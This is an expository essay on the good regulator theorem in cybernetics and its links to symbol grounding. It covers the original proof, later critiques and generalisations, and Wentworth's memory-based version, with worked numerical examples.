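# The good regulator theorem and its link to semantics and symbol grounding

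## Regulation, models and the symbol grounding problem

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It concerns whether anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), whose title states their claim. The symbol grounding problem, which belongs to the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence, is the question of how a symbol comes to mean something. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard statement in 1990. The two topics developed in separate literatures, but in 2021 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an answer to the question about control would do much to answer the question about meaning.

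### Regulation and requisite variety

An air-conditioner is a regulator in the relevant sense because it acts to keep a room's temperature steady while sunshine, wind and visitors disturb it. The system state, S, is the condition of the thing under control, here the heat coming in through walls and windows. The regulator's output, R, is what the machine does in response, such as how hard the compressor runs. S and R together produce the outcome, Z, the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby also apply the scheme to a less mechanical case, a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, the regulator is whatever goes on in the hunter's brain, and the good outcome is a hit.

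A good regulator stops information about disturbances from reaching the thing it protects. Ashby (1956) illustrates this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* with an air-conditioner. If it works well, someone sitting inside with the blinds down cannot tell what the weather is like.

Entropy turns this test into a number. It measures in bits how spread out a variable's values are:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

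Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as small as possible. A room that is equally often at each of four temperatures has an entropy of 2 bits, while a room that stays at 21 degrees has an entropy of zero. They like this measure because it works even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. However, it rewards only constancy, so a room stuck at 5 degrees all winter also has an entropy of zero.

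How far can a regulator push the entropy down? Ashby's answer was the law of requisite variety, "variety" being a count of distinct possibilities. Suppose that eight kinds of weather are equally likely, and that any fixed setting of the machine gives a different room temperature in each. With one setting, all eight temperatures occur. With two settings, a given temperature can turn up at most once under each setting, so it can cover at most two kinds of weather, and at least four temperatures remain. Holding the room to a single temperature takes eight settings. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. Writing D for the disturbance,

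$$H(Z) \ge H(D) - H(R)$$

so 3 bits of weather less 1 bit of settings leave at least 2 bits of temperature. No clever device gets round this, as Ashby pointed out, because the limit comes from the table of outcomes and owes nothing to the machinery. But it rests on the supposition about fixed settings. Thick walls soak up some of the weather before the machine does anything, and Ashby subtracts a further constant for that kind of buffering. A popular version of the law leaves the constant out and demands that a controller have at least as much variety as its surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, rejects that version with the case of a bacterium, which has only two actions (more random movement or less) and copes with a great many different dangers.

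A regulator also needs information about the disturbance. An ordinary thermostat acts only after the temperature has drifted. Its only information comes from the variable it is meant to hold constant, so the better it works, the less information it receives. Ashby concluded that this kind of regulation can never be perfect. A regulator that senses the disturbance directly does not have this limit. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain responds to falling blood temperature, but in the icy air the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby set up their theorem chiefly with this anticipatory kind of regulator in mind.

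### Why modelling was to be compulsory

Requisite variety determines how many different responses a regulator needs, but not which response should follow which disturbance. A machine that picked among eight settings at random would not regulate anything. Conant and Ashby wanted a claim about how responses should be matched to disturbances.

Conant and Ashby had two audiences. The first was engineers and scientists, who in 1970 were already modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. These models were always optional, and a sponsor could object that they were a waste of effort. If a proof showed that regulation requires a model, the designer of an airport's traffic control could start building one without worrying that it would be useless. The second audience was people who study the brain, many of whom had suggested that it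 might work by building models of its environment. Conant and Ashby offered to show that it must, and called the result the foundation of a "theoretical neurology". They compared the brain to the heart. Hydraulic engineers understand pumping well enough to say what a heart should do and to measure how efficiently a given heart does it, and a theory of regulation would provide the same kind of standard for brains.

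The theorem may not support so strong a conclusion. Harwood, in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, says that the original paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

A good part of the trouble lies in the word "model". Conant and Ashby themselves went from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and on to a subway map that is accurate only about connections, and they found no natural point at which models stop. What such cases have in common is that some structure survives the copying. The mathematical term for this is a homomorphism: a mapping h that preserves structure but may merge distinct elements. For two sets that each have a way of combining elements, the condition is

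$$h(a \circ b) = h(a) \circ' h(b)$$

Converting a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour dial is a homomorphism because adding hours before or after the conversion gives the same result. For example, five hours after 15:00 is 20:00, which converts to 8, and converting 15:00 to 3 before adding five also gives 8. The conversion still merges some times, such as 03:00 and 15:00. An isomorphism preserves the structure without merging anything, as when the same dial is repainted in Roman numerals.

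Later writers often measure the tie between a regulator and its system in bits instead. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With M for a regulator's memory,

$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S \mid M)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about S that remains once M is known. If S has eight equally likely values and M records only whether S lies in the upper or the lower four, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2 and the mutual information is 1 bit. That figure gives the amount of information without its content. The posterior gives the content: it is the set of probabilities of the system states given what the regulator has observed. Say a window stands open one day in five, and a draught sensor fires on 90% of the open-window days and 10% of the others. Once the sensor has fired, the posterior probability of an open window is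 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

### How symbols get their meaning

None of this vocabulary involves meaning. One can calculate how much information a sensor carries about a window without asking whether the sensor's state is *about* the window in the way the word "window" is. Philosophers came to that question by thinking about computers.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised system of physical symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. John Searle disagreed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he considered the story-understanding programs that Roger Schank's group had written at Yale. Given a story in which a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, though this is not stated in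 the story. Searle asked whether answering correctly meant that the program understood the story.

He imagined himself shut in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language of which he knows nothing, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match the characters with one another by shape alone, and which characters to pass out in return. The people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and what he passes out the answers. He knows none of this. With good enough rules his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still does not understand a word. But he is doing everything that the computer does, so the computer does not understand either. Its symbols have, in Searle's phrase, "only a syntax but no semantics", and whatever meaning they seem to have comes from the people who write the program and read the output. (He had no quarrel with thinking machines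 as such. Brains are machines, on his view, and they think because of their causal powers and not because they run a program.)

Two of the replies Searle considered matter here. According to the systems reply, the man is only a component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and there would still be no understanding. This answer is less decisive than he made it sound, since a defender can say that the man now houses a second system that understands Chinese although he does not. Searle found that incredible, because he thought the second system had only rules about which squiggle follows which.

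The robot reply is closer to the subject of regulation. According to this reply, a computer's symbols would have real connections with the world if the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. A regulator has this kind of input and output by construction, but if Searle is right, they are not enough for meaning.

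Harnad, who edited the journal to which Searle submitted the article (see the interview *Steven Harnad*), was more hopeful. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) he turned the objection into a question that might have an answer, asking how the meaning of a system's symbols can be intrinsic to the system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more characters, and looking those up leads to still more, without ever reaching what any of them means. An adult who already has a first language might manage this with difficulty, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on the languages they speak and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a *first* language, which is the position of a machine with nothing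 but symbols. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to what it stands for, other than further symbols.

Harnad argued that connecting symbols to the world in the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. In the solution he sketched, a system first forms analogue copies of what reaches its sensory surfaces, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to pick out the features that separate horses from everything else, and attaches a name to the category. Names can then be combined to define new ones. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can recognise a first zebra from the description "horse with stripes", because "zebra" inherits the grounding of "horse" and "stripes". Harnad argued that a device that emits "horse" whenever a horse appears has only an arbitrary response until the name can be combined with other names in propositions.

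*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. Searle's argument is aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad's is aimed only at symbolic AI, and his proposed solution uses neural networks to learn the categories. Grounding is still a concern now that AI has moved on from the programs that prompted the problem. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes it among the constraints that a general intelligence has to meet.

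### Behaving as if, storing and representing

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives a stronger wording of Conant and Ashby's claim, taken from Krippendorff, in which a regulator must "be or have a homomorphic representation" of its system. This wording combines three different claims.

A regulator might only behave as if it had a model. Harnad's example is a thermostat that turns the furnace on below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and off above it. The rule describes the behaviour perfectly, but no part of the thermostat contains the rule. An observer needs only a system's inputs and outputs to establish that it behaves as if it had a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) similarly treat a model as something that an observer can interpret the regulator as having.

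Storing a model requires more than producing the right behaviour. For example, a heating controller might measure overnight how fast the house cools, store the figure, and use it at six in the morning to decide when to light the boiler. The stored figure is a memory, M, whose value depends on the house and affects what the controller does. If someone changed it, the boiler would come on at the wrong time. Two controllers with the same outward behaviour might differ in whether they have such a memory, so a proof about behaviour does not by itself establish what is inside.

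Even a stored figure might not represent anything. To represent the rate of cooling, the figure has to stand for that rate, which means that it can be right or wrong about it. A printed tide table stores a lot of information about the sea, but on Harnad's account its numbers get their meaning from the people who read it. Philosophers disagree about what could settle whether the controller's figure is any different. Searle held that thermostats have beliefs only metaphorically, because people extend their own purposes to their tools. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as summarised by Thompson (1997) in *Symbol Grounding*, held that no state has meaning intrinsically, in brains or anywhere else, and that meaning is always relative to a stance that an observer takes towards a system. On Dennett's view, there is little difference between behaving as if one had a model and representing the world.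 On either view, whether the controller stores a figure is a separate question, which one can investigate by opening the device and examining its parts.

Armstrong argued from the good regulator theorem that anything that controls its surroundings well must model them, and that the internal variables in its model will therefore have mutual information with features of the world. Since he had defined a grounded symbol as one that has such mutual information, it would follow that more powerful agents have better grounded symbols.

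## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

Armstrong's argument begins with the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby correctly proved a short result about probability and entropy, but it is much weaker than the theorem's title suggests.

### The set-up

The system state, S, takes each of its possible values with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an output, R, and a rule ψ turns the two into an outcome:

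$$Z = \psi(R, S)$$

For an air-conditioner, ψ is the physics of the room, which determines the temperature from the amount of sun and the compressor setting, with no randomness. The regulator may behave randomly, so Conant and Ashby describe it by a conditional distribution p(R|S), a table giving the probability of each output in each system state. If a machine always runs at setting 3 on a sunny day, the entry for setting 3 in that state is 1. If it picks between settings 3 and 4 with equal probability, the entry for each is one half. In the theorem, the regulator is represented only by this table, not by its sensors, wiring or program.

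The probability of each outcome follows from the table by adding up all the ways in which that outcome can come about:

$$p(z) = \sum_{(r,s)\,:\,\psi(r,s)=z} p(s)\,p(r \mid s)$$

Since p(S) and ψ are given, the designer controls only p(R|S). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) gives a lower entropy H(Z).

Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities of S to drift slowly, in which case the best regulator drifts with them. They also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. They say that dropping this assumption would complicate the proof but not essentially change it. The assumption fails in very simple cases, including the example below, but they were right that the result does not need it.

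### The lemma and the theorem

Most of the proof is a lemma. If a regulator R is optimal, then all the outputs it ever produces in a given system state lead to the same outcome Z. R's output in that state may be random, but the randomness doesn't affect Z.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes outputs r₁, which leads to the outcome z₁, and sometimes outputs r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Call the outcomes z₁ and z₂ in such an order that z₁ is at least as probable overall. The designer can now make r₁ a little more frequent in that state and r₂ a little less frequent, and leave everything else alone. This moves some amount of probability, δ, from z₂ to z₁, and the entropy changes at the rate

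$$\frac{dH}{d\delta} = \log_2 \frac{p(z_2) - \delta}{p(z_1) + \delta}$$

The fraction is below 1 whenever δ is above zero, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. But we assumed the regulator already achieved the lowest possible entropy, so no optimal regulator can behave like this. Intuitively, if a regulator can produce either of two outcomes in some state, it keeps the outcome more constant by always choosing the one that is already more common.

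The theorem is one step further on. In each state, all the outputs that an optimal regulator uses have the same effect, so the designer can keep any one of them, give it probability 1, and drop the others. The outcome in each state stays as it was, and so does the entropy. Once the designer has done this for every state, p(R|S) consists entirely of ones and zeros, and R is a function of S:

$$R = h(S)$$

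Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind the simplest optimal regulator, and they prove that it "produces events R which are related to the events S by a mapping". They conclude, and nobody disputes, that anyone looking for the best regulator can ignore all the random ones and search only among the mappings from S to R.

### An example with three states

Let S be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the regulator's output R also be 0, 1 or 2, and let the outcome be Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. The following table of outcomes gives the rule ψ.

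| | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| S = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that always outputs 0 leaves Z as spread out as S, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To do better, the regulator has to respond to S. If R = −S (again taking remainders, so the outputs for S = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 1), Z is always 0 and its entropy is zero.

Now suppose this regulator is unreliable when S = 2, outputting 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. By the lemma, shifting probability towards the more common outcome, Z = 0, lowers the entropy, and shifting all of it restores the reliable regulator. If the regulator instead always outputs 2 when S = 2, the entropy rises to 0.92 bits.

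R = 1 − S and R = 2 − S regulate as perfectly as R = −S, but they hold the outcome at 1 and 2 instead of 0. Of the 27 mappings from three states to three outputs, only these three reach zero entropy. There are therefore three optimal distributions of outcomes here, and the assumption of a unique one is false. The lemma doesn't need that assumption, because it only compares an optimal regulator with variants of itself that shift some probability within one state. Harwood, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also found the assumption unnecessary. Mixing two of the perfect regulators at random does not give another perfect one. If a regulator chose between −S and 1 − S by a coin toss each time, Z would be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the entropy would be one bit.

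Suppose the regulator has a fourth output, 3, with exactly the same effect as 0. When S = 0, it can pick between 0 and 3 at random and the outcome is still always 0. This regulator is optimal, but R is no longer a function of S, because the same state can lead to either output. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". As Harwood points out, they mean only that the regulator has needless randomness. They do not require the mapping itself to be simple.

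Last, let Z depend on R alone. For example, S could be the weather and Z the brightness of a lamp in a windowless cellar. A regulator that always outputs 0 holds the outcome constant and has no randomness, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators. R is then a function of S that sends every state to 0, which makes the regulator a model of the weather in the theorem's sense. Yet the mutual information between R and S is zero, so nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching the lamp. A regulator that outputs 3 when S = 1 and 0 otherwise would satisfy the theorem equally well, and it does track the weather, but the tracking serves no purpose.

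### From a mapping to a model

Conant and Ashby wrote that isomorphism can be defined in so many ways that one could assert practically anything, including the title of their paper, and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still thought they had identified a case worth stating.

Readers have had trouble working out what Conant and Ashby proved. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck reading the paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, so he offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth said that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. In his view, Conant and Ashby's claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of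 reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about them.

The paper's title, abstract and theorem make different claims. According to the title, *every* good regulator must be a model. The abstract covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, but it makes the stronger claim that they must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". The theorem keeps the abstract's restriction but does not claim isomorphism. In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that these are all needlessly complex.

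The theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and this restriction excludes even very good ones. Suppose the regulator with R = −S errs at random one time in a hundred in one of its three states. The entropy of the outcomes rises from zero to about 0.03 bits. This is still an excellent regulator for most purposes, but it is not optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. No brain or airport control tower is exactly optimal either, so drawing conclusions about them requires a further argument that near-optimal regulators are nearly models.

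The mapping h can merge states, so "isomorphism" is the wrong word. If S runs from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 2 and the rule for the outcome stays the same, the regulator R = −S mod 3 is still perfect. But it gives the same response to 0 and 3, to 1 and 4, and to 2 and 5. Knowing R provides 1.58 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify S, whereas in the cellar example it provides none.

Even the word "homomorphism" overstates the result, because S and R are sets of values with no structure to preserve, so any function from S to R qualifies. Conant and Ashby had stricter definitions available. Under one, which they took from automata theory, one machine is a homomorphism of another only if their inputs, internal states and outputs correspond and continue to correspond as both machines run. A regulator that met this condition would go through a simplified version of the system's history, which is much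 closer to what an engineer means by a working model. The definition they attach to the theorem requires only that the regulator's output can be computed from the system's state.

The 2022 post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* objects that on this definition a constant function is "isomorphic" to every other function. This happens because the relation is not symmetric, so one may be able to compute R from S but not S from R. The post blames a failure of transitivity, but the relation is transitive. The post also separates two things one might have hoped to learn from the theorem: that a good regulator must use S to work out its response, and that one can recover S from the response. Both fail whenever the outcome does not depend on S. The regulator with the duplicate output is a counterexample to the post's further claim that the mapping exists for all optimal regulators, simple or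 not.

Wentworth also objects that Conant and Ashby introduce regulation as the use of information about a disturbance, but in the proof they describe the regulator by p(R|S), which gives it direct access to S. Suppose the outcome is (S − R) mod 3. The best regulator then just copies S, which a piece of wire could do, even though R = S is a perfect isomorphism.

Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby intended something better, and that a small change brings it out. Instead of S, the regulator receives an observation, X, that determines S exactly. For example, X could be a pair of digits, each 0, 1 or 2, whose sum modulo 3 is S. The same proof then shows that the simplest optimal regulator responds only to the sum modulo 3, so it gives the same output for (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), because S = 1 in all three cases. This is a little more like modelling, since the regulator is equivalent to one that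 first reconstructs S from X and then responds only to S. But the proof establishes only that the two behave the same way. A machine that looked up its output in a list of all nine pairs would also behave that way, without adding the digits.

The theorem leaves out another common sense of "model". In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, a *policy* specifies what the program does in each state, and a *model* predicts what would happen after any action in any state. The note *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that the mapping h is a policy. In the example with three states, the policy R = −S has three entries, and the table of outcomes has nine. Someone who knew only the policy could not tell what would have happened if the regulator had output 1 when S = 0. Many reinforcement learning methods are called "model-free" because they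 learn a policy without learning to predict. By the theorem's standard, these methods produce models too, so the theorem does not help in deciding between model-free and model-based methods, although people often cite it in favour of model-based ones.

The proof does not support the claim about the brain either, at least not in the form Conant and Ashby gave it. They write in their abstract that the brain proceeds, "in learning, by the formation of a model (or models) of its environment". But the proof compares finished regulators and does not cover learning or any other way they might have come about. Harwood makes the same point about all such theorems, which concern optimal behaviour, not how a regulator acquires it.

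People still rely on the theorem. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, found it cited with little discussion in psychology, in neuroscience and in a paper of advice for new graduate students in robotics. People who have examined it closely tend to find it correct but unexciting. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this type are near-trivial corollaries of a more general fact: the probabilities of what one cares about, given an observation, contain all the relevant information in that observation. Wentworth replied that he fully endorsed this view of the original theorem.

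### Low entropy and good outcomes

The word "good" has drawn as much criticism as the word "model". Conant and Ashby first define a set G of good outcomes, such as all the cases in which the shot hits the pheasant. A regulator is good if it keeps the outcome inside G whatever the disturbance. They then mention a numerical measure of error as an alternative, but settle on entropy. The theorem does not use G. If G contains only the outcome 0 in the example with three states, then R = −S succeeds every time and R = 1 − S fails every time, but both are optimal because their outcomes have the same entropy.

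A regulator can satisfy the theorem without doing anything useful. *good regulator theorem* gives the case of an agent that can always reach the same final state by closing its eyes. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one critic described a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose cleaning works on four days out of five and does nothing on the fifth. A regulator that always cleans leaves the streets clean 80% of the time, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.72 bits. A regulator that never cleans leaves them dirty every day, so the entropy is zero. The second regulator is therefore optimal by the theorem's measure, and it counts as a model of the town because it always does the same thing.

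One reply is that Conant and Ashby chose their criterion openly and acknowledged that a mathematician could find cases where it disagrees with the numerical measure of error. A good regulator in their sense keeps outcomes *regular*. This clears them of a mathematical mistake, but the title is harder to defend. An airport manager who reads that every good regulator must be a model will not suppose that "good" includes a control tower under which every flight is reliably late.

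Harwood defends low entropy as one component of success, often necessary for reaching a goal but not sufficient. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25°C by letting the room vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C, but a better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C.

A more ambitious reply is that choosing entropy loses no generality, because one can translate any problem about utility (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) into a problem about entropy. In the same discussion, Wentworth proposed doing this by shifting the scores so that they are all negative, then adding random coin tosses to each outcome, one for every point below zero. Worse outcomes then carry more randomness, so a regulator can reduce the total entropy by avoiding them.

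The translation is not quite right as it stands, because minimising entropy can select the worse regulator. Suppose that one regulator always produces an outcome with a score of −2, and that a better one produces outcomes with scores of −1 and −2 equally often, for an average of −1.5. The padding adds 2 bits of entropy for the worse regulator and an average of 1.5 bits for the better one. But the better regulator's outcomes also vary, which adds another bit, so its total entropy is 2.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the worse one.

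Another participant in the discussion supplied the correction, which is to let the amount of padding depend on how probable the outcome is. With U(z) for the score of outcome z, the number of padding bits becomes

$$-U(z) + \log_2 p(z)$$

plus a constant if necessary. The logarithm is negative, so outcomes that occur only some of the time get less padding, by exactly enough to cancel the cost of their variation. In the example the better regulator's total falls to 1.5 bits, the worse one's stays at 2, and the ranking is right.

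With the correction, the padding depends on p(z), which the regulator controls, so the rule that links outputs to outcomes changes with the regulator. Very rare outcomes would also need a negative number of coin tosses unless the constant is large enough. The original proof does not cover a construction like this, because it requires R and S to determine the outcome completely, and coin tosses break that requirement. Wentworth agreed that the proof does not work with the translation.

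A more direct argument brings goals back in. If the regulator can see S, the designer can choose, for each system state, an output whose outcome has the highest score, picking any one of them if several tie. The result is again a mapping from S to R. The objection about entropy therefore counts against the word "good" in the title but leaves the mapping intact. This argument also makes the theorem look less remarkable, since almost any standard of success produces such a mapping.

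### Noisy outcomes and partial knowledge

Real regulators rarely see the whole state of the system, and the effects of their actions are rarely certain. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which aims to define when a network has a model of the world, credits Conant and Ashby with the idea of defining a model by an isomorphism. But it considers their theorem of little immediate use because the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

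Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, responds to the same limitation by giving up probabilities altogether. The measure of disorder is now the algorithmic complexity K of a record, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it. A temperature log that reads 21 degrees every hour has a very short program, and a log that follows the weather needs a long one. A regulator is good if it makes the record simpler than it would have been without regulation:

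$$\Delta = K(\text{unregulated record}) - K(\text{regulated record}) > 0$$

Ruffini proves that the larger Δ is, the more the evidence favours pairs of world and regulator that share a lot of information. This version applies to a single run and needs no fixed distribution over S. But a large Δ only makes shared information more likely, whereas Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a model is necessary.

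Harwood keeps the original framework but removes two of its restrictions. The regulator receives an observation, X, that may reveal only part of S. The outcome may also be random even when R and S are both known, so a distribution p(Z|R,S) replaces the rule ψ. The question is whether randomness in the regulator can now help to minimise entropy.

Suppose that for some observation the regulator outputs r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let A be the distribution of outcomes that would result if it always output r₁ on that observation, with its behaviour on all other observations unchanged, and let B be the distribution if it always output r₂. The actual distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two, and mixing never reduces entropy below the average:

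$$H\big(qA + (1-q)B\big) \;\ge\; q\,H(A) + (1-q)\,H(B)$$

If A and B differ, the left side is strictly larger. At least one of H(A) and H(B) is no greater than their average, so the designer can do better by always using r₁ or always using r₂. If A and B are the same, choosing at random has no benefit, and the simplicity requirement rules it out. In both cases, R becomes a function of X.

The same reasoning applies to two observations that lead to the same posterior. They don't differ in any relevant way, so responding to them differently is equivalent to choosing at random between two responses, which either raises the entropy or makes no difference. Harwood concludes that the simplest optimal regulator responds only to the posterior.

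A noisy version of the earlier example illustrates this. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and each report is correct with probability 0.8, while each of the other two values has probability 0.1. The regulator does best by outputting the negative of the report. Z is then 0 with probability 0.8, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Now suppose the sensor also has an irrelevant light that is red or green at random. A regulator could make 0 the most likely outcome when the light is red and 1 the most likely when it is green. The entropy would still be 0.92 bits for each colour separately, but across both colours the three outcomes would have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the entropy would be 1.37 bits.

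The example also shows why the result was not obvious. Wentworth had already proved the corresponding theorem for expected utility, where choosing the best response to each observation separately gives the best total. He left open whether it holds for entropy, because there the best response to one observation depends on the responses to all the others. Harwood proved that it holds despite this dependence.

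Harwood notes that a regulator responding only to the posterior is equivalent to one that calculates the posterior and then acts on it, but it need not calculate anything, since the theorem concerns only inputs and outputs. Harwood also regards the set-up as a toy model. When a reader asked for a practical example and pointed out that an ordinary room thermostat senses Z and not S, Harwood could not offer one that met all the reader's objections. Wentworth's stronger theorem does cover the regulator's internal workings, but only for tasks in which the regulator has to remember something.

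## When a regulator must store a model in memory

Wentworth's stronger theorem, the main result of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the regulator a memory that carries information from one moment to a later one. He reaches it in two stages, the first of which still concerns only the regulator's behaviour.

### Responding to the posterior

The first stage is the expected-utility counterpart of Harwood's result. The regulator again receives only an observation, X. Writing u(z) for the score of outcome z, the designer wants to make this sum as large as possible:

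$$\sum_x p(x)\left[\sum_{r,s,z} u(z)\,p(z\mid r,s)\,p(r\mid x)\,p(s\mid x)\right]$$

In the bracket for each observation, x appears only in p(r|x), which the designer chooses, and in the posterior, p(s|x). The designer therefore faces the same problem for any two observations with the same posterior. Responding to them differently would add the needless complexity that Conant and Ashby exclude, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way.

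As in Harwood's version, the regulator need not calculate the posterior. A market trader might follow the rule of bringing a tarpaulin when the swallows fly low or when the far hills look close. If the two signs indicate the same chance of rain, the rule treats them alike, as the theorem requires, even though it contains no probabilities.

### Adding a memory

In the second stage information arrives in two rounds. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in memory, M, and loses the rest. Then it receives Y and has to choose R from M and Y alone. Y sets the task, or in Wentworth's terms selects which game the regulator plays, by changing how R and S turn into outcomes. He takes Y to be independent of X and S, so it carries no news about the state of the system. Wentworth gives four conditions under which M has to be a model:

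- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
- Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
- M holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The tasks are rich enough. For any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best response differs.

To keep the proof short he also assumes that there is only one optimal way to respond. The conclusion is that M takes the same value for two observations exactly when they have the same posterior:

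$$M(x) = M(x') \iff p(s\mid x) = p(s\mid x')\ \text{for all } s$$

The proof uses the idea of a strategy, meaning a full list of responses, one for each possible Y.

If two observations have different posteriors, some value of Y calls for different responses to them, because the tasks are rich. If the regulator stored the same M in memory for both, it would respond to that value of Y in the same way each time and be wrong at least once. An optimal regulator therefore needs different values of M for the two observations.

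Two observations with the same posterior have the same best strategy, by the argument of the first stage applied to each Y in turn. If M took different values for them, the difference would never affect any response. Merging the two values would reduce the information in M without making regulation worse, so a minimal M takes the same value for both.

M and the posterior thus sort the observations into the same groups, which is what Wentworth means by calling them isomorphic. He "at least somewhat" accepted that his version, like the original theorem, is a corollary of the general fact about posteriors in *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*. His version still goes further than the 1970 theorem, because M is part of the regulator, and two machines with different memories no longer count as the same.

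### Insurance against rain

Suppose the trader loses 1 whenever it rains on market day. Each evening she looks at the sky, which has one of four equally likely appearances, and writes herself a note. By morning she has forgotten the sky, and an insurer offers to cover the loss at a price c. S is whether it rains, X is the sky, M is the note, Y is the price, and R is her decision. She does best to buy the insurance whenever the chance of rain is greater than c.

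| Evening sky | Chance of rain | Price 0.5 | Price 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | decline | decline |
| Hazy | 0.6 | buy | decline |
| Low cloud | 0.9 | buy | buy |
| Ring round the moon | 0.9 | buy | buy |

If the insurer only ever charges 0.5, she needs two different notes, one for a clear sky and one for the rest. They occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so

$$H(M) = \tfrac14\log_2 4 + \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

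The notes merge a 60% chance of rain with a 90% chance, because at that price the difference never matters.

If the price may be either 0.5 or 0.75, she needs three notes, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for a complete record of the sky. Hazy skies now get their own note. Low cloud and a ring round the moon still share one because they imply the same chance of rain, although they look nothing alike.

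A set of tasks can be rich even if it is small. Two prices are enough here because one falls between 0.2 and 0.6 and the other between 0.6 and 0.9. A third price of 0.3 would change what the trader does on some mornings, but she would not need any new notes.

### How much work each condition does

*Optimality.* Suppose the two prices are equally likely. With three notes, the trader's expected cost is 0.5 a day. With only two, her best plan is to use one for clear or hazy skies and the other for the rest, which raises her expected cost to 0.5125. Most people would call this good regulation, since she pays only 2.5% more than the minimum. But it is not optimal, so the theorem does not apply, and her memory no longer distinguishes a 20% chance of rain from a 60% chance.

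Wentworth's general defence of such idealisations, in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, is that ideal agents are a limiting case which real agents approach. In this example the defence works up to a point. No fixed rule for writing two notes gets the cost below 0.5125, so a trader with a fixed rule who does better than that must be separating all three posteriors. But the threshold depends on how often each task comes up. If the price were 0.75 on only one day in a hundred, a trader who wrote nothing but "clear" or "not clear" would lose less than 0.0004 a day by it. A task that is rare enough puts almost no pressure on the memory, even though it counts fully towards richness. (Later theorems do put bounds on what nearly optimal agents must have learned.)

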